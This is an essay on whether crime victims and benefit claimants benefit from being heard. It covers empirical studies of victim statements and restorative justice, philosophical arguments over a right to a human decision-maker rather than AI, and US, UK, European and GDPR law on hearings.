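The Netherlands gave victims of severe violent crime the right to speak in court in 2005, partly to help them recover. Lens and colleagues tested whether speaking in court does help. They recruited victims through all 19 district offices of the Dutch prosecution service, and 143 people filled in questionnaires two weeks before the trial and again two weeks after. The questionnaires measured anxiety on a scale from 0 to 21, where 9 or more suggests a clinical problem, and anger on a scale from 0 to 56.

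| Victim's choice | People | Anxiety before | Change in anxiety | Anger before | Change in anger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No statement | 48 | 6.9 | −2.1 | 16.4 | −4.3 |
| Written statement | 55 | 10.7 | −0.9 | 25.1 | −0.3 |
| Spoken statement | 40 | 11.2 | −0.6 | 18.7 | −1.4 |

Victims who made statements were already more anxious before the trial than those who made none, and they improved less. The changes are estimates for someone who began at the average level, so they allow for the different starting points. Among those who spoke aloud, anxiety fell slightly, but the fall could have been due to chance.

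The victims chose whether to speak, and those who did may have been recovering more slowly for reasons that a single questionnaire could not detect, so this does not prove that speaking slows recovery. Two weeks is also a short time. But the study is evidence against the idea that giving a statement brings quick relief. Lens and colleagues expected this, because earlier research had found that talking about a painful event rarely reduces the distress, even though people often describe the conversation as helpful.

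How the court received the victims may have mattered more. In interviews four weeks after the trial, people who had spoken aloud were more likely than the others to say they had received the recognition they deserved. People who felt recognised were also less anxious. However, the researchers measured anxiety two weeks before they asked about recognition, so calmer people may simply have remembered the trial more favourably.

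Robert Davis and Barbara Smith avoided self-selection by randomly choosing which of 293 crime victims in the Bronx would have an interviewer write an impact statement and send it to the court. They reported in 1994 that these victims were no more satisfied with the process than the others. But the victims did not address the judge themselves, so the experiment tested the effect of a written statement more than the effect of speaking in court.

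### Does a statement change the sentence?

Judges disagree about how much victim impact statements influence their decisions. The *2006 WATCH Victim Impact Statement Study* (Schuster and Propen, 2006) quotes one Minnesota judge who said that judges rarely learn anything new even from moving statements, and that sympathy for the victim is not part of the job. Another judge had found some statements "totally decisive" and had rejected plea agreements after hearing them, though not often.

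Defendants object that victim impact statements make punishment depend on emotion. If two men commit the same robbery, one could spend longer in prison because his victim speaks well. A murderer could get a lighter sentence because his victim had no family to speak for them. Supporters reply that the harm a crime causes is part of how serious it is, and that courts already listen to defendants describe their own hardships.

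Experiments with mock jurors partly support the defendants. *Victim impact statements limit the effects of perspective taking on juror decisions* describes studies in which people chose harsher sentences after a statement about physical or emotional harm than after no statement. But the results are inconsistent. In one study, statements about severe emotional harm led to harsher sentences than statements about mild harm, but not harsher than statements that mentioned no emotional harm. In another, the severity of the harm affected death penalty decisions only among jurors who already favoured the death penalty. Mock jurors also know that nobody will go to prison, and a trained judge may be better at setting emotion aside.

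The amount of emotion victims show can also work against them. People tend to believe a victim who cries more than one who stays calm, apparently because they expect victims to be visibly upset. Lens and colleagues found that a very emotional written statement can also backfire if the reader thinks the crime was not serious enough to explain so much distress. Victims therefore have to guess how much distress others expect.

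A judge can protect the defendant by giving the statement no weight, but then the victim may have spoken in the false belief that it would count. The John Howard Society, a Canadian charity that works with people who have been in prison, objects that victims cannot know whether their statements have any effect. A judge could easily tell them in the sentencing remarks, by mentioning what the victim said, which parts affected the sentence and which parts the law required the judge to disregard.

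### Survivors of mass crimes

Some international courts give victims a larger role. In 2009 a special court in Cambodia tried Kaing Guek Eav, known as Duch, who had run a prison where the Khmer Rouge regime tortured and killed at least 12,200 people in the 1970s. Survivors and relatives of the dead could join the case as civil parties, with their own lawyers and the right to question witnesses. For *Victim Participation and the Trial of Duch*, Pham, Vinck and colleagues interviewed all 75 civil parties who lived in Cambodia, about six months after the verdict.

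Seventeen of the 75 had testified, and 15 of those were satisfied with their testimony. But none of the civil parties described a healing effect. On a scale from 1 to 5, they mostly agreed that the trial had made them feel mentally stronger (4.0) but not that it had helped them accept the loss of their loved ones (2.4). Other Cambodians who had lived under the regime gave averages of 3.6 and 2.9. The comparison is weak evidence of the effect of taking part, because the civil parties had suffered more to begin with.

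Eighty percent also agreed that victims had too little time to tell their stories, and 70 percent that Duch had too much time to explain himself. The civil parties who attended most often and understood the trial best were the most critical, although 59 percent of all the civil parties thought the trial was fair.

The International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries war crimes and crimes against humanity in The Hague, lets victims take part mainly through lawyers. For *The Victims' Court?* (2015), Cody, Stover and Balthazard interviewed 622 people who had applied to participate, in Uganda, the Democratic Republic of Congo, Kenya and Côte d'Ivoire. They could not draw a random sample and relied on local intermediaries to find volunteers.

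Few of these victims wanted to travel to The Hague. They valued describing what had happened to them in an application, but few thought a judge needed to read it, and most would have been satisfied if anyone at the court had. In Uganda, only 16 of 151 people complained that they had no voice in the case. One person said with apparent satisfaction, "Our numbers have been entered in the computer in The Hague."

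They were heard much less than this suggests. Joseph Kony, the rebel leader whom the court had charged, was still free, so there was no trial. The judges had admitted 41 victims to the case, while hundreds of other applications piled up in the court's office in Kampala. Only about a third of the people interviewed in Uganda could explain that the ICC was an international court for grave crimes, and many thought it was an aid organisation. People can evidently feel heard even when nobody at the court has read their applications.

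The feeling was hard to sustain without further contact. Nobody in the Ugandan group had met court staff more than three times. People saw repeated visits as a sign of respect, and some felt betrayed by years of silence. *The ICC, A Victims' Court?* (Cody, 2015) quotes a victim who complained that the court "hears the voices of the people who perpetrated this violence" instead of the victims.

In Uganda and Congo, the overwhelming majority of victims had applied mainly in the hope of compensation, and more than a dozen Ugandans said that having a voice did not matter to them. Like the prisoners in California, people with urgent needs may care more about what they get from a procedure than about how they are treated.

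### Meeting the offender

In a restorative justice conference, the victim speaks directly to the offender. A trained facilitator, often a police officer, seats both in a circle with their families or friends. The offender describes what they did, the others describe the harm, and together they try to agree on how the offender could repair it. The meeting usually lasts one to three hours.

*Restorative Justice Conferencing (RJC) Using Face-to-Face Meetings of Offenders and Victims* (Strang, Sherman and colleagues, 2013) reviewed ten trials that chose at random which cases went to a conference. In most of the trials the conference was added to the ordinary process, and in two it replaced prosecution. The researchers interviewed 734 victims.

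| Trials | Satisfied, conference group | Satisfied, comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra (two trials) | 60% | 46% |
| United Kingdom (seven trials) | 72% | 60% |
| Indianapolis (one trial) | 92% | 68% |

Conferences also produced apologies. Almost 90 percent of the Canberra victims wanted one, and 72 percent of the conference group received one, compared with 19 percent of those whose cases went to court. Among Canberra's victims of violence, 45 percent of the court group said they would harm the offender if they had the chance, but only 9 percent of the conference group did. These last two figures are rough because they come from about 80 interviews.

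Some evidence suggests that victims' mental health improves too. Angel, Sherman and colleagues, in *Short-term effects of restorative justice conferences on post-traumatic stress symptoms*, studied 192 victims of burglary and robbery in London. Within a month, 49 percent fewer victims in the conference group had clinical levels of post-traumatic stress than in the comparison group. In an earlier analysis that Strang and colleagues report, the benefit lasted at least six months but narrowly missed the usual standard for ruling out chance. Nobody measured the victims' symptoms before the conferences, so the result depends on random assignment having made the two groups similar at the start.

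*The Psychological Impact of Restorative Justice Practices on Victims of Crimes*, a review of 35 studies, also reports less post-traumatic stress and anger after such meetings, with mixed results for anxiety. These results are more encouraging than those from the Dutch courtrooms, likely in part because the offender in a meeting has to listen and reply.

In the ten trials, researchers assigned cases only after both victim and offender had agreed to meet. This makes the comparison fair but limits it to people who were willing. The results can't be extended to victims who dread seeing the offender again, or to offenders who feel no remorse.

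The trial procedure may also have exaggerated the benefit. Victims in the comparison group had agreed to a conference and then did not get one, so some of the difference in satisfaction may reflect their disappointment. The trials also cannot show which parts of a conference helped, because it combines many things, including the victim's story, the offender's explanation, the apology and the support of friends. *Separating the "Deed" From the "Done-To"* makes the same criticism of most research on contact between victims and offenders.

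### Invited to speak, then turned away

The Cambodian court had accepted many civil parties only provisionally. In its verdict, it ruled that 22 of the 75 in Pham and colleagues' survey did not qualify, including five who had testified. To qualify, people had to show that they had survived the prison or had a close bond with someone who died there, and the court had given little early guidance about this. Those it rejected felt anger, helplessness, shame and worthlessness, and some hid the news from their families. One called the decision "an injustice to me and my dead relatives".

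They might have felt better if the court had turned them down before the trial. Strang and colleagues similarly found that victims who expected to meet the offender at a conference, but never did, were among the most dissatisfied in the research trials.

Speaking can be painful even when the court keeps its promises. In *I can feel sad about it and I can worry*, people affected by the 2019 mosque attacks in Christchurch, New Zealand, describe giving and watching impact statements. Some felt relieved and others felt overwhelmed. One attended all four days of the sentencing and came away upset and angry from reliving the attack and hearing other people's stories.

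Victims who testify about the facts may also face hostile questions, because the defence is entitled to test their evidence. Two of the 17 who testified in Cambodia disagreed that the court had treated them fairly, though Pham and colleagues do not say whether their questioning was the reason.

Courts also restrict what victims may say. At the time of the Dutch study, victims could describe the consequences of the crime but not discuss the facts or ask for a particular punishment. The Cambodian judges stopped civil parties from commenting on the sentence and from questioning Duch about his character. Such limits help protect the accused's right to a fair trial. But victims who learn about them only after writing a statement have to watch someone cut parts of it.

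These harms may be more common than the research suggests. *Separating the "Deed" From the "Done-To"* points out that very few studies of restorative justice look for harm, and that victims who had a bad experience may not want to be interviewed about it.

### Who has to be listening?

Victims can gain different things from different listeners. Only the offender can explain the crime and apologise for it, but the apology has to be believable. The Cambodian civil parties rated the sincerity of Duch's apology at an average of only 2.3 out of 5.

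A judge can acknowledge publicly that someone wronged the victim. According to *Being in two minds*, an article about Dutch courts, impact statements achieve their purpose only if the victim gets an empathic response. The Cambodian court also addressed the wider public by printing the names of the accepted civil parties and their dead relatives in its judgment. About a third of the civil parties had joined the case to honour a relative's memory, and for them a permanent public record may have mattered more than any conversation.

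The listener may not need to be in the same room. *Rapid Video Responses (RVR) vs. Face-to-Face Responses by Police Officers* reports a randomised trial in Kent, England, in which some victims of domestic abuse spoke to a police officer by video instead of waiting for a visit. Among victims who were anxious when they called, over 70 percent of the video group later reported feeling less anxious, compared with almost 60 percent of those visited in person. The video group reached an officer much sooner, which may explain the difference. In both groups, victims spoke to a human officer with the power to act.

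No study has tested what happens when a machine replaces the judge, offender or court official who listens to a victim. The experiments in which AI messages made people feel heard do not answer this question, because those people wanted comfort, whereas many victims want someone with authority to state that a wrong took place. A program could still help victims by reading every application in the Kampala office within a day, telling people early if they do not qualify, and sending the regular news that the Ugandan victims wanted.

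Joan's position resembles a victim's if the benefits office stops her payment by mistake, because the office is then both her judge and the party that wronged her. An official who restarts the payment can also apologise for the mistake. A program can print the same apology, but Joan may doubt that anyone at the office is sorry, or even knows what happened.

Researchers could test how much it matters that the listener is human without denying any victim the chance to speak. Every victim in a group of cases would make a statement and receive a point-by-point reply. A judge would write half of the replies and a language model the other half, and each reply would be truthfully labeled with its author. Asking the victims six months later whether they felt acknowledged would give the first direct evidence of whether the listener has to be human.

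## Is there a moral right to be heard by a human?

Experiments can show how much people want to be heard by a human, but not whether anyone owes them that. People also want larger benefits and shorter queues, and wanting something does not by itself give them a right to it. A moral right is a claim that others have a duty to respect, even if the law does not require it and even if respecting it is a burden. If Joan has a moral right to be heard by a human, the benefits office wrongs her by giving her only a machine hearing, however quickly the machine restarts her payment.

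Philosophers and lawyers have offered several arguments for a moral right to be heard by a human. Some support a human listener or decision-maker, but others support only a process that responds to reasons, which a machine might be able to provide.

### The judge who falls asleep

Fuller (1978), in *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication*, defined adjudication by how people take part in it. An election guarantees voters a vote, and adjudication guarantees the parties a chance to argue their case. The judge at a livestock show must be impartial too, but need not listen to the farmers, so Fuller does not count this as adjudication. Slightly simplified, the argument runs:

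1. The parties to a case take part in the decision only by presenting proofs and arguments.
2. Their participation is a farce if the judge ignores the arguments or makes no attempt at a rational decision.
3. Therefore the judge must attend to the arguments and reach a decision that reasons can support.

This conclusion would apply to any judge, human or not. Fuller points out that a judge who sleeps through the lawyers' arguments deserves a condemnation that a voter who dozes off in front of the television does not. A machine that follows the arguments may meet the standard that the sleeping judge fails. Fuller's argument therefore supports a process that responds to reasons. It supports a human judge only if we also assume that only humans can respond to reasons, which few people had cause to doubt in 1978.

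Fuller also thought that some problems do not suit adjudication because each possible answer affects many people in different ways. Suppose the benefits office considers raising its threshold for stopping payments, so that recorded wages must exceed declared wages by $500 instead of $100. Fewer people would lose money by mistake, the office would miss more overpayments, and the queue for staff would change for everyone. Joan can argue about her overtime, but a hearing in her case cannot settle what the threshold should be. A right to be heard in one's own case therefore addresses only some of the problems an automated system can cause.

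### A view of one's own

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron defends hearings on grounds of dignity in *The Rule of Law and the Importance of Procedure* (2011). Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025), in *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, explain that for Waldron a litigant is an autonomous and responsible person, whom the court should consult about both the facts and the law. As premises and a conclusion:

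1. The law applies rules to people who have their own view of what they did and what the rules require.
2. Applying a rule to someone without considering that view treats them as an object, much as an inspector deals with a dilapidated house.
3. Therefore whoever applies the rule must let the person express their view, and must consider it.

This requires more than collecting facts. If the office's website had a box for the month Joan did the work, the data match could use her answer and her payment would continue. But Joan also reads the rule to mean that late wages belong to the month when she earned them. A program with a date box treats her as a source of data. To treat her as Waldron requires, it would have to consider her reading of the rule and be able to accept or reject it. The argument therefore supports a listener that can understand what she means, and a human one only if machines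 cannot do that.

In *Administrative Due Process: The Quest for a Dignitary Theory* (1981), the American administrative law scholar Jerry Mashaw argued that the state owes people procedures that protect their self-respect. He reasoned that the way the state reaches a decision affects people's self-respect as well as their interests, and that a procedure they cannot understand or take part in can damage self-respect even when the result is right. He spelled out what the state owes through values such as equality, comprehensibility, participation and privacy.

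These values can conflict. An official who questions Joan about her debts lets her participate but intrudes on her privacy, and some people find it less humiliating to confide in a machine. Mashaw's argument supports a process that people can understand and take part in. It also supports providing a human listener for people whom a machine would confuse or degrade. But he did not think that dignity always requires something like a trial. *Bureaucratic Justice* (1983), his study of American disability benefits, defended a well-managed bureaucracy as a form of justice in its own right.

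### Judges who could be judged

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, give a reason to keep human judges even if machines become better at judging:

1. In a democracy, judgment should be a form of self-rule, so those who judge should also be liable to be judged.
2. A machine cannot stand trial or suffer a punishment.
3. Therefore machines should not judge people, however accurate they are.

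Their main example is the criminal jury, whose members could one day be defendants themselves. They suggest that courts will be ready for robot judges when robots can also be defendants.

If this argument works, it supports having a human make the decision, not merely listen. But many human decision-makers hardly meet its standard. A citizen who decides asylum claims will never need asylum in that country, and an official with a secure salary may never claim Joan's benefit. If the roles only have to be reversible in principle, that possibility gives these officials little reason to be careful, but if a reversal has to be likely, the argument rules out these officials as well as machines.

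In *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) objects that role reversal is a means to other ends, and that a society with AI judges might achieve those ends in other ways. For example, a law could require ministers' tax and benefit claims to go through the same program as everyone else's, so that the people who control the program have a reason to keep it fair.

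Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023), in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, reply that role reversal makes mercy possible, and that nobody can automate mercy even in principle. But a program can easily shorten a sentence when a defendant shows remorse, so their reply succeeds only if mercy is more than a shorter sentence, perhaps because it has to come from someone who can think "that could have been me". This is plausible when a judge is about to send someone to prison. It gives little reason for a human to hear Joan's case, because she is asking for money she is entitled to and doesn't need mercy.

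### Someone who answers for the decision

*The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law* (Tasioulas, 2024) begins with Plato's description of two kinds of doctor. One hurries between enslaved patients and prescribes by trial and error, without explaining or listening. The other treats free citizens, discusses the illness with them and prescribes nothing until they agree. Tasioulas compares the first doctor to a machine-learning system trained on a vast amount of data. Even if both doctors prescribe the right medicine, only the free patient also gets a discussion of the illness and a say in the treatment.

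In court, Tasioulas thinks, part of this is answerability:

1. People have reason to value a decision from someone who takes responsibility for it and can answer to them for it.
2. Taking responsibility requires a commitment, which a person makes after weighing the reasons for and against it.
3. Machines cannot commit themselves to a decision, or to following the law at all.
4. Therefore people lose something of value when a machine judges them, even if it judges correctly.

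Tasioulas accepts that humans are responsible for choosing and building the machine, but distinguishes this from responsibility for deciding a particular person's case. The director of Joan's benefits office can defend the choice of program to all claimants at once, without ever having heard of Joan, but an official who decides her case has to defend that decision to her.

This argument supports a human decision-maker, because the sympathetic call-centre worker cannot answer for a decision that someone else made. But if Joan appeals, and an official hears her and then upholds or reverses the decision, that official has answered for it. The argument therefore allows a machine to decide first, as long as people can reach a responsible human afterwards.

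Tasioulas also defends a value closer to solidarity, which he calls reciprocity. Citizens use their reason to follow the law, officials use theirs to apply it, and each can recognise that the other is doing so. They deal with each other as human beings and usually as members of the same political community. A machine is neither a human being nor a member of that community, so if reciprocity has value in itself, it is another reason to have a human decide. It is hard to know how much weight to give reciprocity. Tasioulas concludes that these values do not rule out AI judges in general, and that societies should weigh them against accuracy and cost for each proposed use.

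### A new human right?

Shany, a scholar of international law, has asked whether a human decision should become a human right. Shany (2023), in *From digital rights to international human rights*, finds it hard to derive this right from existing ones such as privacy, freedom of expression and due process. The argument for recognising it would then be:

1. International law should recognise a new human right when an important interest needs protection that existing rights do not provide.
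2. People have an important interest in not being subject to automated decisions, and existing rights do not protect it.
3. Therefore international law should recognise a right to a human decision.

The second premise needs support from the other arguments, since an interest is not important merely because no treaty mentions it. *The Case for a New Right to a Human Decision* (Shany, 2023) therefore tests the proposal against past justifications for new human rights.

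Human rights are universal and place obligations on states, so a human right to be heard by a human would demand a lot of them. Tasioulas cites backlogs of 30 million court cases in India and 100 million in Brazil. Where a human decision would take ten years, a right to one might be worth less to a litigant than a machine hearing next week. Human rights are also inalienable, but that need not mean anyone has to exercise them. A litigant could accept a machine's decision in one case and still ask for a human in the next.

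Shany's argument supports a human decision-maker, but Shany's later *A Right to a Human-to-Human Interaction* (2024) proposes a right to interact with a human. A listener who does not decide Joan's case could satisfy that right, while an official who never meets her could satisfy a right to a human decision.

### Judging by results

Volokh (2019), in *Chief Justice Robots*, would judge a judge by the decisions it produces:

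1. People need judges in order to get decisions that are fair, sound and affordable.
2. If a machine's written opinions regularly beat those of human judges in the eyes of expert lawyers, its decisions are at least as good.
3. Therefore people should accept such a machine as a judge, provided it is safe from hacking.

On this view, a judge's oath and sense of responsibility are valuable only as means to good decisions. Tasioulas rejects the first premise, pointing out that people care how someone reaches a decision as well as what it is. Most of us, for example, want to choose our own partner even if a government analyst would choose better.

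The second premise also has a weakness when applied to hearings, because an opinion can be persuasive precisely because it leaves something out. A panel of lawyers who had only Joan's two printouts might admire an opinion that wrongly disqualified her. Volokh's contest would need judges who know what Joan would have said. The argument would then support a process that brings out the facts and responds to them, but it would not require anyone in that process to be human.

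Defenders of machines also point out that real officials are often hurried, biased or inattentive. Tasioulas mentions a study of American asylum cases assigned at random, in which one judge admitted 5 percent of applicants and another 88 percent. Peluso Lopes (2025), in *Bias in Adjudication and the Promise of AI*, reviews evidence that judges' biases affect bail, the assessment of witnesses and sentencing, but argues that machines threaten fair procedure in ways that human judges do not. Solove and Matsumi (2024) think that decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations that algorithms cannot yet handle, but accept that humans often review algorithms badly.

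Tasioulas replies that a human judge at least offers the possibility of a real explanation and a responsible decision, and so a reason for hope. That is little comfort to someone whose judge admits one applicant in twenty. Still, the failings of officials show that a human is not enough for a proper hearing, not that a human is unnecessary, just as unfair trials do not disprove a right to a fair one. These failings do make insisting on a human more harmful, since some people will lose their case because the human made a mistake that a machine would have avoided.

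### Better machines

The American law professor Aziz Huq argues in Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong?* that people should have a claim to a well-calibrated machine, meaning roughly one without systematic faults. The argument is:

1. Both humans and machines make mistakes, and letting individuals appeal can add mistakes as well as remove them.
2. What people can reasonably demand is a system that does not fail systematically.
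3. A well-calibrated machine may meet this demand better than a human.
4. Therefore people have a right to a well-calibrated decision, and no general right to a human one.

An example illustrates the first premise. Suppose a machine refuses 200 claims, 20 of them wrongly, and everyone appeals to officials who look at the same file and get 85 percent of cases right. The officials correct 17 of the 20 mistakes but also reverse 27 of the 180 correct refusals, which leaves 30 mistakes instead of 20. If also talking to the claimants raises the officials' accuracy to 95 percent, only 10 mistakes remain.

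An appeal decided on the same file can therefore do harm where an appeal with a hearing would help. Whether an appeal helps also depends on which mistakes are worse. Most people would accept some wrong payments to avoid leaving someone without money for rent. Huq also worries about who appeals. In his example of an algorithm that sets school grades, individual appeals tend to make the results more regressive, which suggests that better-off students gain the most from them.

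Robodebt supports Huq's second premise. People won individual cases at the tribunal, but income averaging stayed in place, and a right to a well-calibrated system would have addressed the real fault. But somebody has to discover such faults, and people with unusual cases are often the first to notice them. Joan's complaint about her own payment is also evidence that the data match goes wrong whenever an employer pays late.

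Huq's argument supports a process without systematic faults, and a human hearing only where it improves that process. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* describes the aim as "better machines rather than their substitution with humans", but adds that Huq accepts machines may be worse at some decisions. Neither point addresses Tasioulas's view that people lose something even when a machine decides correctly.

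### Challenges that can succeed

Metikoš and van Domselaar try to combine these concerns. They compare four theories of why people in court should be able to contest the AI tools that judges use. On the economic theory, a procedure is worth having if the mistakes it prevents would cost society more than running it does. On the second theory, Ronald Dworkin's, people have a right to win when the law is on their side, so a wrong decision does them a moral harm that savings elsewhere cannot cancel. The third theory, like Waldron's argument, is based on the dignity of rational people, and the fourth on their standing as equals.

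Under the economic and Dworkinian theories, a challenge has value only if it might correct a mistake, so these theories offer little to people who could never find one. Under the theories of dignity and standing, taking part has value for its own sake, but a friendly explanation that misdescribes how the system works might meet their requirements. Metikoš and van Domselaar call this danger procedural fetishism. They prefer the relational theory, but add that people must have a real chance of finding mistakes. An explanation should therefore concern the person's own case and describe what the system really did, even if this sometimes requires a simpler and less accurate system. Courts should also help people who lack the time, money or knowledge to use the explanation.

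In Joan's case, a statement that the data match is usually reliable would be true but would not help her. A letter citing a change in her household as the reason might sound plausible, but it would lead her to try to prove who lives with her.

This argument supports a process that responds to reasons, and help in using it, but doesn't require a human listener. For some people, though, a human may be the only help that works. Metikoš's dissertation, *Enabling contestation* (2026), goes further and argues that courts should build the means of challenge into their AI systems during development, because it may be too late to add them afterwards.

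It is also becoming harder to say what a human decision is. *The right to human decision* (2026) distinguishes a right to contest an AI decision before a human, a right to opt out of AI decisions, and a right to keep machines out of some decisions altogether. It warns that people and machines working together will blur the line between human and AI decisions. *“Hard” Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence* (2026) gives the example of the British judge Colin Birss, who asked ChatGPT to summarise an area of law and put the resulting paragraph in a judgment. Birss already knew the answer and could vouch for it, so the decision was still plainly human, but a judge who did not know the answer could have published the same paragraph.

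### When the machine can follow an argument

Tasioulas developed his case from a 2021 lecture, when the obvious examples of automated systems were classifiers. One had learned to tell wolves from huskies partly by detecting snow in the picture. Even if such a system decided cases correctly, it would not do so for legal reasons, and a second program that supplied legal reasons afterwards would hide the real cause. Tasioulas calls this "fool's gold". In *Hardwiring Hercules?*, Cox thinks the strongest current arguments for human decision-makers rest on explainability, because other writers have reduced the remaining principles to a right to a better decision, whether a human or a machine makes it.

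Current language models weaken this argument, since they can consider Joan's reading of the rule, question it and answer it. Their stated reasons may still differ from what caused the decision, but an agency can test for that. It could rerun Joan's case with only the month of her overtime changed, then do the same with her spelling and her name. If only the change of month alters the decision, the date probably affected it as the stated reasons indicate. The agency could repeat the test hundreds of times, which nobody can do with a human judge, who would remember the case.

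Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, would not accept this. He argues that an AI's output comes from correlations between features such as syntactic patterns in legal texts, so it cannot rest on the reasons that a valid judgment needs, even when it matches what a good judge would decide. But describing how a system works does not settle whether it responds to reasons. A judge's brain works by electrical signals between cells, and we still say that an argument changed the judge's mind. If a model's decisions still follow the relevant reasons when the facts are new and the wording is unfamiliar, it meets Fuller's standard and probably most of Waldron's.

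Improving a model's conversation affects the arguments from role reversal and answerability much less. However well the model replies to Joan, it has no benefits of its own to lose and nothing at stake if it is wrong.

### Respect with nobody there

Suppose Joan receives a thoughtful letter about her overtime and feels respected. She assumes an official wrote it, but a program did, and nobody at the office has read her explanation. Most people would agree that respect is more than this feeling, and that Joan is missing something, if they imagined a mother who treasures her son's letters, not knowing that he lost interest years ago and a neighbour has been writing them. The mother really is comforted, but by a false belief that her son writes to her.

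The letter to Joan would be less deceptive if it were honestly labelled, and it might even reflect some respect. A town that builds a wheelchair ramp shows respect for the people who need it, even though the ramp feels nothing. Similarly, an agency treats claimants as people whose accounts matter if it pays for a program that carefully processes what they say, lets the program correct mistakes, and checks that it does so. This respect comes from the humans who set up the system and does not depend on anyone being in the room.

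But the agency does not know what happened to Joan, just as the town does not know who uses the ramp. Recognition from someone who knows her story requires a listener who can understand it and care about it. If programs cannot do this, improving their replies will not give her that recognition. Joan may not miss it much if her payment was late and the office quickly fixed the problem. A Dutch parent whom the state wrongly called a fraudster has a stronger claim, because the accusation judged their character in the name of their community. Taking it back properly seems to require a person who knows that it was false and has the authority to say so.

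## What human hearing does the law already require?

What Joan can demand in court depends on where she lives, whatever the benefits office owes her morally. Older rules, made on the assumption that the listener would be human, oblige authorities to hear people. Newer laws on data and AI restrict what a machine may decide alone, and courts have begun to limit how much of a judge's or arbitrator's work a machine may do. These newer rules often mention humans but rarely require them to listen to the person affected.

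### Before or after the money stops

American law gives Joan her best chance of talking to an official. In *Goldberg v. Kelly*, the New York welfare case, the U.S. Supreme Court treated welfare as an entitlement for eligible people, which the state can take away only by due process. Before a payment stops, the recipient must be able to appear in person, present evidence and arguments aloud, question hostile witnesses and bring a lawyer. The official who decides must be impartial, rely only on the rules and the evidence from the hearing, and give reasons. If this applied to Joan, an official would have to hear about the overtime before stopping her April payment.

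The Court left open whether people have a right to speak when they dispute only the law. If Joan's scheme counted wages in the month when the employer pays them, she and the office would agree on every fact, and *Goldberg* might entitle her only to write a letter.

Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Court refused to extend *Goldberg* to disability benefits. A state agency had sent George Eldridge a questionnaire, obtained reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, and written to tell him that he no longer seemed disabled. Eldridge replied in writing, and the government stopped his benefits. He could have a full hearing later, but the wait for a decision was typically more than a year.

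To decide whether this was enough, the Court weighed three factors:

- how much the person stands to lose
- how likely the existing procedure is to produce a mistake, and how much an additional safeguard would help
- the government's interest, including the cost of that safeguard

Eldridge lost on all three factors. His benefit did not depend on poverty, so the Court assumed that he was less likely than a welfare recipient to be left destitute. It also reasoned that medical reports are easier to assess on paper than a claimant's honesty, and that hearings before every cut-off would be expensive. Justice Brennan, dissenting, pointed out that Eldridge had lost his home and furniture, and that the whole family was sleeping in one bed.

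American courts still use these three factors to decide most disputes about what procedure the government owes someone. Joan's case falls between the two precedents. Like the welfare recipients, she depends on the money. But if she knew that the date of the overtime mattered, a letter from her old employer could settle it, much as a doctor's report could settle Eldridge's condition.

None of the factors includes respect, and Jerry Mashaw criticised the Court for this omission in 1976. American law recognises that a hearing has some value apart from its result, but it awards little money for the loss of that value alone. In *Carey v. Piphus* (1978), Chicago schools had suspended two pupils without a proper hearing. The Supreme Court held that if the suspensions were justified, and the pupils could not prove that the lack of a hearing had itself harmed them, they should receive no more than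 one dollar.

### Something relevant to say

British judges have given more weight to respect. In *Osborn v. Parole Board* (2013), the Supreme Court held that the authorities should have given Osborn and two other prisoners oral hearings. Lord Reed, writing for a unanimous court, accepted that hearings lead to better decisions but gave two other reasons for holding them. Citing Jeremy Waldron's work on dignity, he said that hearings avoid the sense of injustice people feel when nobody listens to them. He also said that hearings support the rule of law, because officials who listen to people with relevant information are more likely to act as the law requires.

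Under *Osborn*, the parole board should hold a spoken hearing if important facts are in dispute, or if it needs to hear the prisoner's explanation to judge its credibility. It should also hold one if the prisoner can reasonably argue that they need a face-to-face meeting to put their case properly. The board must not refuse a hearing just because the prisoner is unlikely to be released, or to save time and money. Many more prisoners got hearings after the ruling, and a long queue built up.

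Lord Reed's principle covers people who have something relevant to say about the decision. Joan does, because her claim depends on when she worked the overtime. If it depended only on when she was paid, *Osborn* would probably give her no right to speak about the overtime, although on the relational view the office would still owe her a hearing. Even a court that values respect for its own sake holds that it is owed mainly to people who might affect the result.

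### When a European court can decide on paper

Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds 46 countries, guarantees "a fair and public hearing" by an independent and impartial tribunal. It applies to criminal charges and to disputes over civil rights, which include most welfare benefits. However, the European Court of Human Rights does not always require the hearing to be spoken. In *Jussila v. Finland* (2006), it allowed a Finnish court to decide from written submissions whether a man had to pay a tax surcharge of about €309, because the case did not depend on whether a witness was believable.

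In *Ramos Nunes de Carvalho e Sá v. Portugal* (2018), the European Court of Human Rights listed situations that call for a spoken hearing. A judge may need to check whether the authorities got the facts right, to clarify a particular point, or to form an impression of the people involved by letting them explain their personal situation. An earlier case, *Göç v. Turkey* (2002), illustrates the last of these. A man sought compensation for time in police custody, and the Turkish courts set the amount without hearing him. The European court held that he should have been able to describe his distress to them in person, since documents could prove how long the police had held him but not what it had been like.

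Article 6 allows a machine to decide first if an independent tribunal can later decide the facts afresh. In *Tsfayo v. United Kingdom* (2006), a woman had applied late for housing benefit and said she had a good reason. A review board disbelieved her, but its members were councillors from the council that would have had to pay part of the benefit. She could go to the High Court, but it had no power to hear her evidence again, so the European court found a violation. Joan could rely on this case if her only appeal were to a court that could not reconsider when she did the overtime.

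National law may require an authority to hear people before it decides. Germany's Administrative Procedure Act does so for most decisions that take away a right, but it lets authorities skip the hearing when they issue decisions by automatic means. The same act requires an authority that uses automatic means to consider relevant facts a person has supplied that the automatic process would not have found. Social benefits have their own code. German law therefore recognises the problem in Joan's case, that the machine has no field for what she knows, but under the general act she might have to volunteer the information without being asked.

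### A right against decisions by machine alone

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly serious effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the person has explicitly consented to, or that EU or national law authorises.

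Under the exceptions for contracts and consent, the person can still obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. For decisions that a law authorises, Article 22 requires the law to contain suitable safeguards but does not list them. A public benefits office would usually rely on such a law, so Joan's rights would depend on what her national parliament wrote into it.

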